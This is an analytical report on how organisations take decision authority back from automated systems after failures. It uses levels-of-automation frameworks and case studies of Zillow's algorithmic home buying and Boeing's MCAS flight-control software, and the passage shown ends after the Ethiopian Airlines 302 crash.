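# Taking decision authority back from automated systems after failures

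## What it means to delegate a decision to a system and take it back

Companies and governments use software for many decisions that people used to make, such as pricing houses, working out whether someone owes the state money, and adjusting the controls of aircraft in flight. Sometimes the software's output goes to a person, who then decides. When the output can take effect without a person approving it first, the organisation has given the software decision authority. The term "automated decision system" covers both arrangements, whether the software follows fixed rules or uses a model that learned from data.

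Organisations also take this authority back, often after a failure. The property company Zillow closed Zillow Offers, its algorithmic home-buying business, and Boeing limited what its MCAS flight-control software could do. The general term "withdrawal" covers any such step, whether the organisation scraps the system, suspends it or keeps it with less authority.

### Flagging, holding and refusing a claim

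Suppose a clinic sends an insurer a claim for treating a patient, and software checks the claim before the insurer pays. If something looks wrong, the software might flag the claim for an investigator, hold payment until someone has reviewed the claim, or refuse the claim and leave the clinic to appeal.

A system that flags a claim has no decision authority, because the investigator still decides, while a system that refuses a claim has full authority over it. A hold is harder to classify because it takes effect without anyone's approval but only delays payment. The delay can hurt a small clinic with wages to pay, and if nobody works through the queue for six months, a hold does much the same damage as a refusal.

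Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, uses software in more than one of these ways. *Medicare* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examines the Fraud Prevention System of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme. The system analyses claims to find providers with suspect billing patterns and sends leads to contractors, who investigate. It accounted for about 20 percent of the agency's fraud investigations in fiscal years 2015 and 2016. The system also denies some claims by itself, using automated checks against Medicare's payment rules. GAO reports that one check denies physicians' claims that raise the payment by misidentifying where the treatment took place. These checks do not deny a claim on risk alone, and suspicions are left to the contractors.

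According to MeriTalk, a trade news site citing GAO's work, in fiscal 2016 the automated checks denied nearly 324,000 claims and saved more than $20.4 million, and 90 providers had their payments on hold because of investigations that the system had supported. The savings come to about $63 per denied claim, and paying someone to study each one would probably have used up much of that. Avoiding that expense is the ordinary reason for giving software decision authority, and it is a reasonable one.

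An older CMS manual for contractors made nearly the same distinction as the definition above. When a contractor had asked for more documents and received none within 45 days, the denial could count as "automated review" if no human had intervened, but it counted as routine review if someone had.

The weak point of any such test is that a person can intervene in name only. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a survey study of 448 software developers at Microsoft, warns that people who hand over too much may end up having to "rubber-stamp" work they no longer understand well enough to judge. A clerk who approves every proposed refusal in five seconds has little more than formal authority. It matters both whether a rule required approval, which documents usually show, and whether the approver exercised real judgment, which takes more investigation.

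### Levels of automation

Engineers have had a vocabulary for these differences since the 1970s. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, an MIT technical report, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they proposed levels of automation to counter the idea, common at the time, that a system is either automated or not.

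Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, reprints the scale in its familiar ten-level form. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first, and the levels differ only in whether the human is told afterwards. At level 10 it ignores the human. Cummings describes the scale as mainly about who has the authority to make the final decision, so it suits the study of withdrawing that authority.

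Ten levels are more than the subject needs. How many options the computer lists makes no difference to its authority, and neither does whether it sends a notice afterwards (though the notice matters a great deal to anyone trying to spot errors). Five positions are enough:

| Position | Levels on the ten-level scale | What happens to a suspicious claim |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | A clerk checks it without software |
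| Advice | 2–4 | The software flags it and an investigator decides |
| Approval | 5 | The software drafts a refusal, which goes out once a clerk signs |
| Veto | 6 | The refusal goes out tomorrow unless a clerk stops it today |
| Alone | 7–10 | The refusal goes out at once |

A system gains decision authority when the person's role changes from approval to veto. Choudhuri and colleagues use a similar five-level scale, adapted from earlier work by Endsley and Kiris, and put what they call the "decision-making boundary" at the same point, where a person's sign-off becomes optional. The same clerk may sit at the same screen before and after this change, but the effect of doing nothing is different. If the clerk is ill or has 400 other files to read, the refusal stays in the drafts folder under approval but reaches the clinic under veto.

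The developers in that survey were more willing to let AI make decisions in tasks that demanded more mental effort. These are stated preferences from one company's programmers, so they may not apply to benefit offices or trading floors. If they do, people hand over decisions in the work that leaves them the least attention for using a veto.

A single scale also doesn't show which functions are automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out, and gives each function its own level of automation. An insurer's software might collect and score claims with no human involvement but refuse one only after a clerk signs. The insurer can therefore take back the decision without changing the scoring.

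Parasuraman and colleagues also point out that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", so the staff who get a decision back may not be able to do what their predecessors did. Some of the people who used to make the decision will have lost practice and others will have left. If the software let the insurer take on ten times as many claims, the old manual process will not be able to handle them.

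Cummings notes the criticism that such levels focus on dividing control between human and computer and neglect how the two might work together, and she adds that nobody meant them as rigid design criteria. The more serious gap for withdrawing authority is that a level describes how one decision is made, but not how many decisions there are or how much harm a wrong one can do. Software that approves $20 refunds on its own has the same level as software that refuses to pay for surgery on its own. Any account of a system's authority therefore has to give its range as well as its level.

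### Ending, suspending, narrowing and reinstating

Ending means permanently removing a system from a task. The task then goes back to people, passes to another system, or is no longer done.

A suspension is a stop that the organisation means to be temporary, with conditions for restarting. Decisions become manual, or perhaps the system drops to advice if staff still look at its output, and the organisation keeps the option of restoring its old role. On the day of the stop, a suspension can be hard to tell from an ending. The evidence is in the conditions, which set out what has to happen before a restart and who judges whether it has happened. If nobody ever meets them, the suspension becomes an ending, often without an announcement.

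Narrowing keeps the system running but limits what it can do alone. One way is to move every decision down the scale, so that refusals that used to go out immediately now wait for a clerk's signature. Another is to set a cap. The insurer might let the software keep refusing claims under $500 by itself but require a signature for larger ones. The system then has two positions on the scale, alone for small claims and approval for large ones, and anyone who looks only at the small claims will see no change.

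Designers of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, build in similar limits from the start. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of autonomy from undersea vehicles through driving automation to AI. It includes a level at which the agent involves the user only when it needs approval in specified risk scenarios. Adding scenarios to the list narrows the agent's authority, and removing them restores it.

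Reinstatement is the return of decision authority to the same system or to a successor. Most of the difficulty in classifying cases comes from successors. An agency may publicly scrap one program and, two years later, give the same power to another program with a different name. This counts as reinstatement because the agency withdrew decision authority and then restored it, even though the software is different. Reinstatement can also be partial. The insurer may restore automatic refusals for billing errors and keep requiring a human signature for everything else.

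An override is when a person changes or blocks the system's output in a particular case, and none of these words applies to it. A supervisor who reverses one refusal helps one clinic, but the system keeps issuing refusals as before.

### Repairs and cancelled projects

Repairing a system does not change its authority to act. If the insurer's software has the wrong code for outpatient treatment, a programmer can correct the code, but the software will still send refusals immediately. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that an agent's autonomy is a design decision separate from its capability. If they are right, an organisation can improve a system's capability without changing what it may do alone, and can reduce its authority even if its performance has not declined.

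One software update may both repair a system and narrow its authority. A repair changes which claims the software picks out for refusal, while narrowing changes what happens to a claim after the software has picked it out. An organisation's own label for the update is little help in telling them apart, since "upgrade" sounds better than admitting that it no longer trusts the software to do the task.

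The closest research on the subject, *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024), analysed 40 campaigns against algorithms. It defines abandonment as an organisation's decision to stop designing, developing or using an algorithmic system because of its actual or potential harms. It also separates abandonment from repair, which corrects flaws while the system keeps operating and includes case-by-case overrides by social workers. Abandonment is broader than the withdrawal of decision authority in one respect, because it includes proposals that were never built. A fraud model that an agency drops at the planning stage never had any authority to withdraw, and neither did a pilot whose results no one acted on. Abandonment is also narrower in another respect, because it excludes systems that stay in use with less power. The number of abandoned algorithms is therefore a poor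 estimate of the number of withdrawals.

### Five questions for every case

Cases from housing, aviation and welfare have little in common on the surface. The same five questions make them comparable:

1. What did the system decide alone?
2. When did the first documented warning come?
3. Who forced the change?
4. What replaced the system?
5. Did the authority return?

The answer to the first question consists of a level, a range, and any evidence of how seriously people took their power to approve or veto.

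The second question includes the word "documented" because people tend to remember, after a failure, that they had doubts all along. A dated letter, test result or complaint is better evidence than memory, but hindsight can still distort how we read it, because the warning that turned out to be right may have arrived with thirty that were wrong.

The person who signs the order to stop using an automated system is often not the one who brought about the decision. Johnson and colleagues describe abandonment as a decision "from above", by an owner, vendor or governing body, that usually follows calls "from below", from the people the system affects and their advocates. For example, a minister may announce a decision that a lawsuit had already made unavoidable.

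An organisation's choice of replacement shows what it thought the problem was. Hiring reviewers, writing a simpler rule and dropping the task altogether reflect very different diagnoses. Any statement about whether the authority returned always needs a date, because authority that has not returned may still do so later.

### Why the fault and the trigger can differ

The fault is what was wrong with the system or with the way the organisation used it. The trigger is the event or ruling that directly led to the system's withdrawal. The two are often far apart in time and subject, so a withdrawal does not necessarily mean that someone found the fault.

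Johnson and colleagues divide the process of abandoning an algorithm into six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. The phases can repeat and overlap. Some owners dropped an algorithm within hours of the discovery of harm, while other harmful systems ran for years. One reason for long delays is that the people who notice a fault first, such as clinic billing staff or a junior analyst, seldom have the power to stop the system. Those who do have that power may know of the fault but judge it cheaper to tolerate, until a court case or newspaper report changes their assessment.

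Stated reasons also need to be read with care. Johnson and colleagues worked from public material, and they suspect that organisations had other motives they did not name, such as pressure from shareholders or financial projections. An announcement that cites public concern is good evidence that the concern existed, but weaker evidence that it led to the board's decision.

In the insurer example, the software has the wrong code for outpatient treatment and refuses thousands of valid claims. Clinics complain for two years and get form letters back. Then a judge rules, in a case about something else, that the refusal notices are unlawful because they give no reasons, and the insurer suspends automatic refusals the next morning. The ruling on the notices is the trigger for the suspension, but the fault is the wrong code. If the insurer addresses only the trigger, it will rewrite the notices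 to satisfy the judge and resume automatic refusals with the wrong code still in place.

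## Zillow's algorithmic home buying, 2018 to 2021

Zillow and a group of its shareholders have argued since 2021 over what went wrong in the company's home-buying business, whereas everyone could agree on the fault in the insurer example.

Zillow runs a large US property website. Until 2018 it earned most of its revenue from advertising and from fees for matching buyers and sellers with estate agents, according to *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022), an early ruling in a shareholder lawsuit by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington. In April 2018 Zillow began buying houses itself through a new business, Zillow Offers. It paid owners in cash, made repairs and put the houses back on the market, which the trade calls iBuying, for "instant buying". When Zillow closed the business in November 2021, it blamed its inability to forecast house prices. The shareholders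 allege that managers had been raising the algorithm's prices.

### How Zillow arrived at an offer

An offer usually started from the Zestimate, an algorithm's estimate of a home's current value. Zillow had published Zestimates since 2006, and they covered over 100 million homes. Jaeger's *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), which sets out the shareholders' case, describes the later steps. An owner who liked the Zestimate asked for an offer. A pricing analyst adjusted the figure, and further models predicted how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. Zillow based its initial offer on the predicted resale price. If the owner wanted to go on, a team inspected the house, Zillow subtracted repair costs, and the owner received a final offer with a choice of closing dates seven to 90 days away.

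Under this arrangement the software had little decision authority, because an analyst could change its price before the owner saw it. In February 2021 Zillow removed that step in some markets and began showing the Zestimate as a live initial cash offer. By June about 900,000 homes in 23 markets qualified. The software now set the opening price alone, although Zillow still inspected a house before committing to buy it.

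### Why today's value was not enough

Zillow charged sellers a fee, much like an agent's commission. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Jaeger cites, it meant to make no more than 2 percent on the resale so that sellers would not feel cheated. Managers set a "guardrail" of plus or minus 2 percent for the return on each home before interest.

Because its margin was so thin, Zillow had to predict what a house would sell for after it had closed the purchase, made repairs and found a buyer. Rich Barton, the chief executive, told analysts that the business depended on forecasting prices accurately three to six months ahead. Even if a Zestimate was exactly right on the day of the offer, Zillow would lose money if the market fell 3 percent before the house sold.

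The evidence of accuracy that Zillow gave investors was mostly about current prices. In February 2021 its chief analytics officer, Stan Humphries, said that owners who turned down Zillow's offer and sold elsewhere had sold for within 1 percent of that offer. This is a fair check on a valuation, but it covers only the owners who refused, and Zillow's profits depended on the ones who accepted. Owners know things about their homes that aren't in a model's data, and they are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. Zillow's offers could therefore be right on average and still be too high for the homes it bought.

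The first dated public sign of forecasting trouble came on 4 May 2021, when Allen Parker, the chief financial officer, told analysts that Zillow was still refining its models to catch up with the rapid rise in house prices. Its resales in the first quarter had returned about 5.5 percent before interest, far above the guardrail, so it had been paying too little for homes rather than too much. It had also bought only 1,856 homes in the quarter, when its long-term goal was 5,000 a month. This was a warning that the forecasts could miss by more than the whole margin, although the errors were making Zillow money at the time.

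### From the pause to the closure

Purchases then rose to 3,805 homes in the second quarter and 9,680 in the third. On 4 October, analysts at RBC Capital Markets warned that Zillow's listings in Phoenix suggested it had overpaid for many homes.

Bloomberg reported on 17 October that Zillow had stopped taking on new purchases. The company confirmed the next day that it would sign no more contracts before the end of the year, citing a backlog of renovations and a shortage of labour and supplies. The suspension appeared temporary. Zillow had also paused buying when the pandemic began in early 2020, and had started again within months.

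This time Zillow did not resume buying homes. On 31 October the investment bank KeyBanc reported that Zillow had priced 66 percent of its listed homes below what it had paid for them, by an average of 4.5 percent. The next day Bloomberg reported that Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion. On 2 November, along with its third-quarter results, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would wind down Zillow Offers.

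Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow had sold 3,032 homes in the quarter, while RealTrends (2021), a property trade outlet, gave 3,036. By either count, Zillow had bought about three homes for every one it sold. Michigan Public described $304 million as the programme's loss. In Zillow's accounts, that figure is a write-down, a cut in the recorded value of homes for which the company had paid more than it now expected to get. It is part of a $422 million pre-tax loss in the segment that contained Zillow Offers. The company also said it would cut about a quarter of its workforce, which RealTrends put at about 1,605 jobs.

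Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. The October pause applied only to new contracts, so Zillow still had to honour those it had signed. According to the complaint, it bought 8,594 homes in the fourth quarter, nearly as many as in the third. Even if an organisation stops a system from making offers in a day, it may spend months paying for those already accepted.

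Zillow's management closed the business without being forced to by a regulator or court. It did so when it had to report the losses, after outside analysts had spotted the overpayment in public listings. The losses prompted the closure, rather than the fault that had caused them.

Barton blamed the unpredictability of house prices, which he said "far exceeds what we anticipated", and said that expanding further would make earnings and the balance sheet too volatile. Some outsiders found this convincing. Ali Wolf, chief economist at the housing research firm Zonda, said that "COVID broke our models" and that it was no big surprise they struggled, according to Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*. Barton's explanation also fits what happened in the spring, when the forecasts were too low.

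### Project Ketchup

The shareholders give a different account. Their suit was first named for one investor, Dibakar Barua, and is now called *Jaeger v. Zillow* after the lead plaintiff, Jeremy Jaeger. The next three paragraphs contain only allegations, which Jaeger draws from press reports and from five former employees unnamed in the complaint.

In early 2021, Jaeger alleges, Zillow was missing its purchase targets and falling behind Opendoor, the largest iBuyer. A senior vice president called the situation "code red" at a staff meeting. Management then launched Project Ketchup, a pun on "catch up", which relied mainly on automatic additions to the offer price that staff called overlays. In a later order, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc., et al* (2024), summarised the allegation as managers raising the algorithm's price by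 up to 7 percent. One of Jaeger's witnesses, a data scientist, recalled that the national average was 7 to 8 percent by July, so the increases on some homes must have been larger.

A former acquisitions analyst said that he entered the details of a house in a spreadsheet and calculated a price, and the system then added a sum labelled OCS, for "offer calibration system". He could change other values in the sheet but not that one. The additions started at around $10,000, and he recalled one of $75,000 on a house he had priced at $800,000. At first about a tenth of offers included an addition, and by September 2021 nine in ten did.

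He also says he told his manager the additions were spoiling the valuations, and that colleagues complained on Slack, the company's chat system, to the machine-learning team, which replied that everything was working properly. Any surviving messages would be dated warnings from months before the pause. The legal complaint relies on people's memories of the messages and on press reports, which are weaker evidence.

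Jaeger argues that people overruled a sound algorithm, but his witnesses disagree about who set the additions. The data scientist believed that the pricing team set them, and he said that Zillow left the algorithms unchanged. The analyst believed that the additions reflected where the machine-learning team expected values to be in 60 to 90 days, though he could give no specific basis for this. If the analyst is right, the additions were a forecast, and Barton was telling the truth when he said the forecasts had failed.

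Zillow's lawyers have argued that adjusting a pricing model is no different from adding an overlay to its output. This is a reasonable description of the software, because anything that automatically changes the price is part of the system that sets it. The argument is less persuasive about responsibility, because somebody chose how large the additions would be. If the algorithm produces $400,000 and Zillow pays $428,000, the extra $28,000 results from that person's choice.

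In August 2021 Zillow told shareholders that its record number of purchases directly reflected, among other things, its progress in strengthening its pricing models. It did not mention overlays. Three months later it blamed poor forecasting for the losses on homes it had bought in the same period. If the shareholders are right about the overlays, the algorithm was only partly responsible for the record purchases and the losses.

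The additions also changed who had authority inside the company. The shareholders call Project Ketchup a human decision, and managers did make it, but it replaced the judgment of the analyst with the spreadsheet with a number he could not edit.

### A 7 percent increase on a $400,000 home

Zillow wanted to sell 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, an average of $400,000 each. Suppose the models and the analyst price such a home at $400,000, and Zillow will make 2 percent, or $8,000, after fees and costs if it buys at that price and its forecast is right. Increasing the offer by 7 percent adds $28,000 to Zillow's costs without changing the resale price, so the $8,000 profit becomes a $20,000 loss.

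That sum depends on an accurate forecast, and the forecast was wrong in early 2021. Zillow was making about 5.5 percent per home, or $22,000 on this home. The table shows the result for both markets.

| Offer | Profit or loss if the forecast is right | Profit or loss if resale is as strong as in early 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| $400,000 (no increase) | $8,000 profit | $22,000 profit |
| $416,000 (4 percent more) | $8,000 loss | $6,000 profit |
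| $428,000 (7 percent more) | $20,000 loss | $6,000 loss |

Zillow's guardrail allowed a profit or loss of up to $8,000 on a home at this price. In a market like that of early 2021, the unaltered offer falls well outside the guardrail, while both raised offers fall within it. This comparison is the best argument for Zillow's side. In Zillow Group's June 2026 *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asks the Supreme Court to take up the case, its lawyers write that the company made manual adjustments to improve the accuracy of its algorithms and to avoid offering sellers too little. They write that price growth slowed sharply in the summer of 2021 and that the earlier adjustments then "began to overshoot the mark".

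Both sides now accept that the adjustments ended up too high, but they disagree about why Zillow made them. The two motives, making offers more accurate and buying more homes, are hard to separate, because offers that were too low would also explain why Zillow was buying too few homes, and raising them would fix both problems. If Zillow was correcting for fast price growth, it should have reduced the correction when growth slowed. The former analyst says that the additions instead spread to nine offers in ten by September and continued until November. If he is right, accuracy may explain the first increases but not the last ones.

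Zillow may also have counted the same price growth twice. In mid-June it launched a neural-network version of the Zestimate that it said would react more quickly to the market. To the extent that the new model had already caught up with prices, anything Zillow added to make up for the old model's slowness was overpayment.

The size of the write-down is roughly consistent with both the shareholders' account and Zillow's, so it does not settle which is right. It comes to about $31,000 for each home that Zillow bought in the third quarter, slightly more than a 7 percent increase on a $400,000 house. Even an adjustment made in good faith would leave a gap of about this size once prices stopped rising so fast.

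A cleaner test would be to estimate what Zillow would have earned at the unaltered prices. The analyst did something like this when his managers asked him to review houses that had not sold after 60 or 90 days. He says he always found that the house would have sold at his own price, but he had a stake in the answer because Zillow judged his performance partly on the accuracy of his valuations. Many owners would also have refused to sell without the additions, so subtracting 7 percent from each purchase price would not show what Zillow would have earned that quarter.

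Part of the loss came from repair delays rather than the offer price. The shareholders allege that Project Ketchup also cut what Zillow paid contractors and how much work it ordered on each house, and that contractors began to turn jobs down. A former manager recalled that in one south-eastern market the number of homes awaiting or undergoing repairs rose from about 300 to 700 by June, and that about 1,000 needed work by September. Business Insider reported that an unsold home cost Zillow around $225 a day. At that rate, a 36-day delay uses up the $8,000 profit in the example. A delay also means the house is resold later, when forecasts are less reliable. Zillow blamed its backlog on shortages across the economy, but contractors told Business Insider that Opendoor and Redfin, another rival, often paid more for the same work.

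### What the courts have decided

The suit is about Zillow's shares and only indirectly about the price of its houses. Jaeger claims that the company misled people who bought its stock between 5 August and 2 November 2021 when it credited better pricing models for the rise in home purchases and called its renovation savings durable.

In December 2022 Judge Thomas Zilly let nearly all of the case go ahead. At that stage a judge has to treat the shareholders' allegations as true and decide whether they make a plausible claim, so his ruling is not a finding that they are true. He rejected Zillow's argument about overlays and model adjustments because it contradicted the complaint, which described the overlays as human decisions and the models as automated.

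In August 2024 he certified a class, which allows Jaeger to sue on behalf of all the affected shareholders. The Ninth Circuit, the regional federal appeals court, upheld the certification in September 2025 and declined in January 2026 to rehear the case. Zillow petitioned the Supreme Court on 5 June 2026.

The petition raises a narrow question about Zillow's share price, which did not rise noticeably when the company praised its models in August 2021 but fell steeply after the bad news that autumn. Jaeger argues that the price would have fallen earlier if Zillow had told the truth in August. Zillow replies that this reasoning works only if the autumn news corrected the August statements. When the Supreme Court refuses such a petition, the class stays in place and the case continues in the lower court. A refusal does not decide whether the allegations are true. At the time of the petition,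 no court had decided whether Project Ketchup caused the overpayment.

Zillow's lawyers argue that the autumn announcements of the pause and the closure corrected nothing, because they did not reveal any manual adjustments to the algorithms. The release of 2 November indeed does not mention them. This is awkward for Zillow, because a reader of that release would have concluded that the algorithms had failed to predict the market, without knowing that the company had been altering the algorithms' prices.

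### What Zillow withdrew

Zillow stopped buying homes but kept publishing its Zestimate valuations. Jaeger's complaint, dated six months after the announcement, describes the Zestimate in the present tense as a figure that owners can look up on the company's website. In early 2021, a Zestimate could serve as an opening cash offer without an analyst checking it. After the closure, it was again information that an owner could use or ignore, as it had been before 2018.

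Zillow could make this change without believing that the Zestimate had become less accurate. Publishing an estimate that is 4 percent too high for a $400,000 home misleads the owner but costs Zillow nothing directly, while making an offer with the same error costs it $16,000. Barton told analysts that the company was not confident enough in future prices to risk its own capital.

Zillow stopped buying homes, so it neither replaced the system nor returned the pricing decision to its analysts. In June 2026, the company's lawyers were still writing about Zillow Offers in the past tense, which suggests that the program had not resumed.

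The closure applied only to Zillow, which had about a quarter of the iBuying market at the end of 2020. Opendoor had been buying homes with the help of algorithms since 2014, Offerpad since 2015 and Redfin since 2017. These rivals' results are a better test of Barton's explanation than anything in the lawsuit. If house prices were too unpredictable for anyone to run such a business safely, companies that kept buying through the same slowdown should have lost similar amounts on each home. If they did not, the likelier causes are particular to Zillow, such as the overlays, the speed of its expansion and its quarrel with its contractors. However, a rival could also have limited its losses by charging higher fees or making lower offers, without forecasting prices any better.

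## Boeing's MCAS flight-control software

Zillow closed the business that its pricing software served, but Boeing kept its failed software and limited what it could do. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is part of the flight controls of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered passenger service in May 2017, and it can push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. False readings from a single sensor triggered it on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people, and regulators grounded the MAX worldwide. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let it fly again after 20 months, with the limits on MCAS in place.

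### Why Boeing added MCAS

The horizontal stabiliser is the small wing at an airliner's tail. On the 737 the whole stabiliser can tilt, which pushes the nose up or down. Pilots make moment-to-moment corrections with the control column, which moves the elevators, hinged panels along the stabiliser's rear edge. To avoid having to keep pulling or pushing the column, they trim the aircraft by pressing switches on the control wheel that tilt the stabiliser itself.

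A plane's angle of attack is the angle at which its wing meets the oncoming air. A larger angle gives more lift until the airflow breaks away from the wing and the wing stalls. The 737 measures the angle with a vane on each side of the fuselage.

The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. The rules require a pilot to pull harder on the control column as the angle of attack rises, but the FAA (2020) explains that at high angles these engines make the column feel lighter than the rules allow. Boeing chose to restore the missing force with software called MCAS. When the angle of attack passes a threshold, MCAS tilts the stabiliser nose-down, and the pilot has to pull harder to keep the nose where it is.

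Boeing needed MCAS to meet the rules on how the control column feels, though news reports often call it an anti-stall system. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the order that set the terms of the plane's return to service, a MAX in normal flight should never reach an angle of attack high enough to activate MCAS. Most crews could therefore expect that it would never activate on their flights.

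### What MCAS could do alone

MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. It acted without anyone's approval, which puts it at the autonomous end of the levels of automation. It tilted the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, by up to 2.5 degrees in one activation, so a full activation took about nine seconds. The 2.5-degree maximum applied only at low speed, where the stabiliser has less effect.

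Pilots could override MCAS with the trim switches on the control wheel, which always took priority over the software. They could also disable it altogether with a pair of cutout switches on the console between their seats. These switches cut electrical power to the motor that moves the stabiliser, so the crew then had to trim with a hand-turned wheel.

Earlier 737s gave pilots another defence, because pulling back on the column interrupted any automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser. MCAS could not work alongside that feature, because it is meant to act at high angles of attack, which a plane usually reaches when the pilot is pulling back. The flight control computer therefore disabled the feature while MCAS was moving the stabiliser. This made sense given the purpose of MCAS, but it meant that pilots could no longer stop MCAS from pushing the nose down by pulling back on the column,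 which is the natural reaction to a dropping nose.

The original MCAS also read the angle of attack from only one sensor at a time, although the plane had two. If that sensor read falsely high, MCAS could activate in ordinary flight. When a pilot trimmed the nose back up and released the switch, the software reset. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS activated again. Even a brief press of the trim switch started this cycle.

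The 2.5-degree limit therefore applied to each activation, not to the total, because each command moved the stabiliser by a set amount regardless of its current position. For example, if MCAS tilts the stabiliser 2.5 degrees nose-down and the pilot trims back 1.5 degrees, the next activation starts with the stabiliser already 1 degree out. If the pilot makes the same correction again, it is 2 degrees out after two rounds and 4.5 degrees out at the end of the third activation. These figures are illustrative, and real commands get smaller as a plane speeds up. A pilot can hold the plane level by cancelling every movement in full, but will gradually lose control if each correction falls a little short, even when using the correct switch.

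Boeing had meant every MAX to display a message, AOA DISAGREE, when the two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. By mistake, the display software linked the message to an optional gauge, so it worked only on planes whose airlines had chosen that gauge. The FAA says Boeing found the error after the MAX entered service. The message would have alerted a crew that one of the sensors was wrong, but it would not have stopped MCAS.

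The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account of how Boeing came to build the system this way. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation. They found that Boeing had rejected the idea of an indicator light for MCAS, and that its chief project engineer had approved the system without fully understanding it. They also accused Boeing of withholding crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the FAA itself lists the main technical faults (the single sensor, the repeated activations and the faulty message) among the problems Boeing had to fix.

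### Lion Air 610

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air MAX. A repair shop in Florida had rebuilt the replacement sensor the year before. Indonesian investigators concluded that someone had miscalibrated it during an earlier repair and that nobody had noticed.

A test during installation should have exposed the error. In November 2018 Boeing and the US National Transportation Safety Board fitted another MAX with a sensor deliberately set about 33 degrees off. The plane's maintenance display showed -31.9 degrees when the vane was at zero, far outside the permitted 5 degrees either way. The mechanic supplied photographs of his work, but they showed a different plane, and the investigators could not establish that anyone had tested the Lion Air sensor properly.

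MCAS activated on the plane's next flight, to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the two pilots at the controls what to do. They used the cutout switches and landed safely. The captain then recorded several of the warnings he had seen in the maintenance log, a day before the crash. He left out the most useful information, which was that the stabiliser had moved by itself and that the crew had cut its power.

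The same plane left Jakarta the next day as flight 610, with a crew who had no record of how the previous crew had saved it. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The plane hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

The false reading triggered warnings as well as the nose-down movement. On the flight to Jakarta, it had set off disagreement warnings for both airspeed and altitude, along with the stick shaker, a motor that rattles the column to warn of a stall. Pilots respond to a stall warning by lowering the nose, but here the software was already pushing it down. The pilots of flight 610 had to work out which of these signals were true while flying by hand close to the ground.

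Boeing had assumed that a crew would trim away the heavy column forces from an unwanted MCAS activation. The Indonesian investigators found that both Lion Air crews pulled back on the column first and did not trim consistently. Near the end of flight 610, the first officer's trim inputs were too small to cancel MCAS's stabiliser movements, and the flight recorder registered a force of 103 pounds (about 47 kilograms) on the column. By then the stabiliser was so far out of position that the elevators could not compensate, and the crew could no longer hold altitude.

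The cutout switches would still have disabled MCAS, as they had the day before, but a crew had to recognise the problem as a runaway stabiliser before using them. MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts and stopped when the pilots trimmed. In 2020 the FAA approved a new description of the fault in the pilots' checklist, which covers movement that is wrong for the flight conditions as well as continuous movement. That change suggests the old wording had made an intermittent fault harder to recognise.

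### An emergency directive that changed only the pilots' instructions

Indonesian investigators gave the FAA data from the flight recorder on 4 November. The FAA made a preliminary risk assessment the next day and concluded that it had to act urgently. On 7 November it issued an emergency directive requiring crews to follow a revised runaway-stabiliser procedure in certain conditions.

The directive did not reduce MCAS's authority. The software on every MAX could still act on data from one sensor and activate again after pilots trimmed against it. The FAA had improved the instructions for overriding the system, but those instructions help only if the crew recognises the problem in time.

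The FAA thought this was enough for the time being, partly because of the flight to Jakarta. It concluded from the data that an average crew with no prior warning could work out the failure and deal with it using existing procedures. This inference was weak because the evidence available in November 2018 came from only two flights, on the same plane with the same fault. The crew that survived had a third pilot in the cockpit, who was free to watch while the others struggled with the controls, and he was the one who understood the problem. The next crew had only two pilots and crashed.

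The FAA's normal method also explains how it could call a danger urgent and still let the planes fly. Its specialists estimate the risk to the whole fleet and to a single plane if nobody fixes the fault. If the risk exceeds the agency's guideline, they work out how soon the fault must be corrected. An interim measure can allow time to develop a permanent one, provided that the estimate is sound and the measure works. After issuing the directive, the FAA told Boeing to address the software. The House staff harshly criticized the risk analysis from this period under the heading "Gambling with the Public's Safety".

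### Ethiopian Airlines 302 and the grounding

Four months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off normally from Addis Ababa, and then its left angle-of-attack sensor began giving false readings. MCAS activated four times. The plane crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

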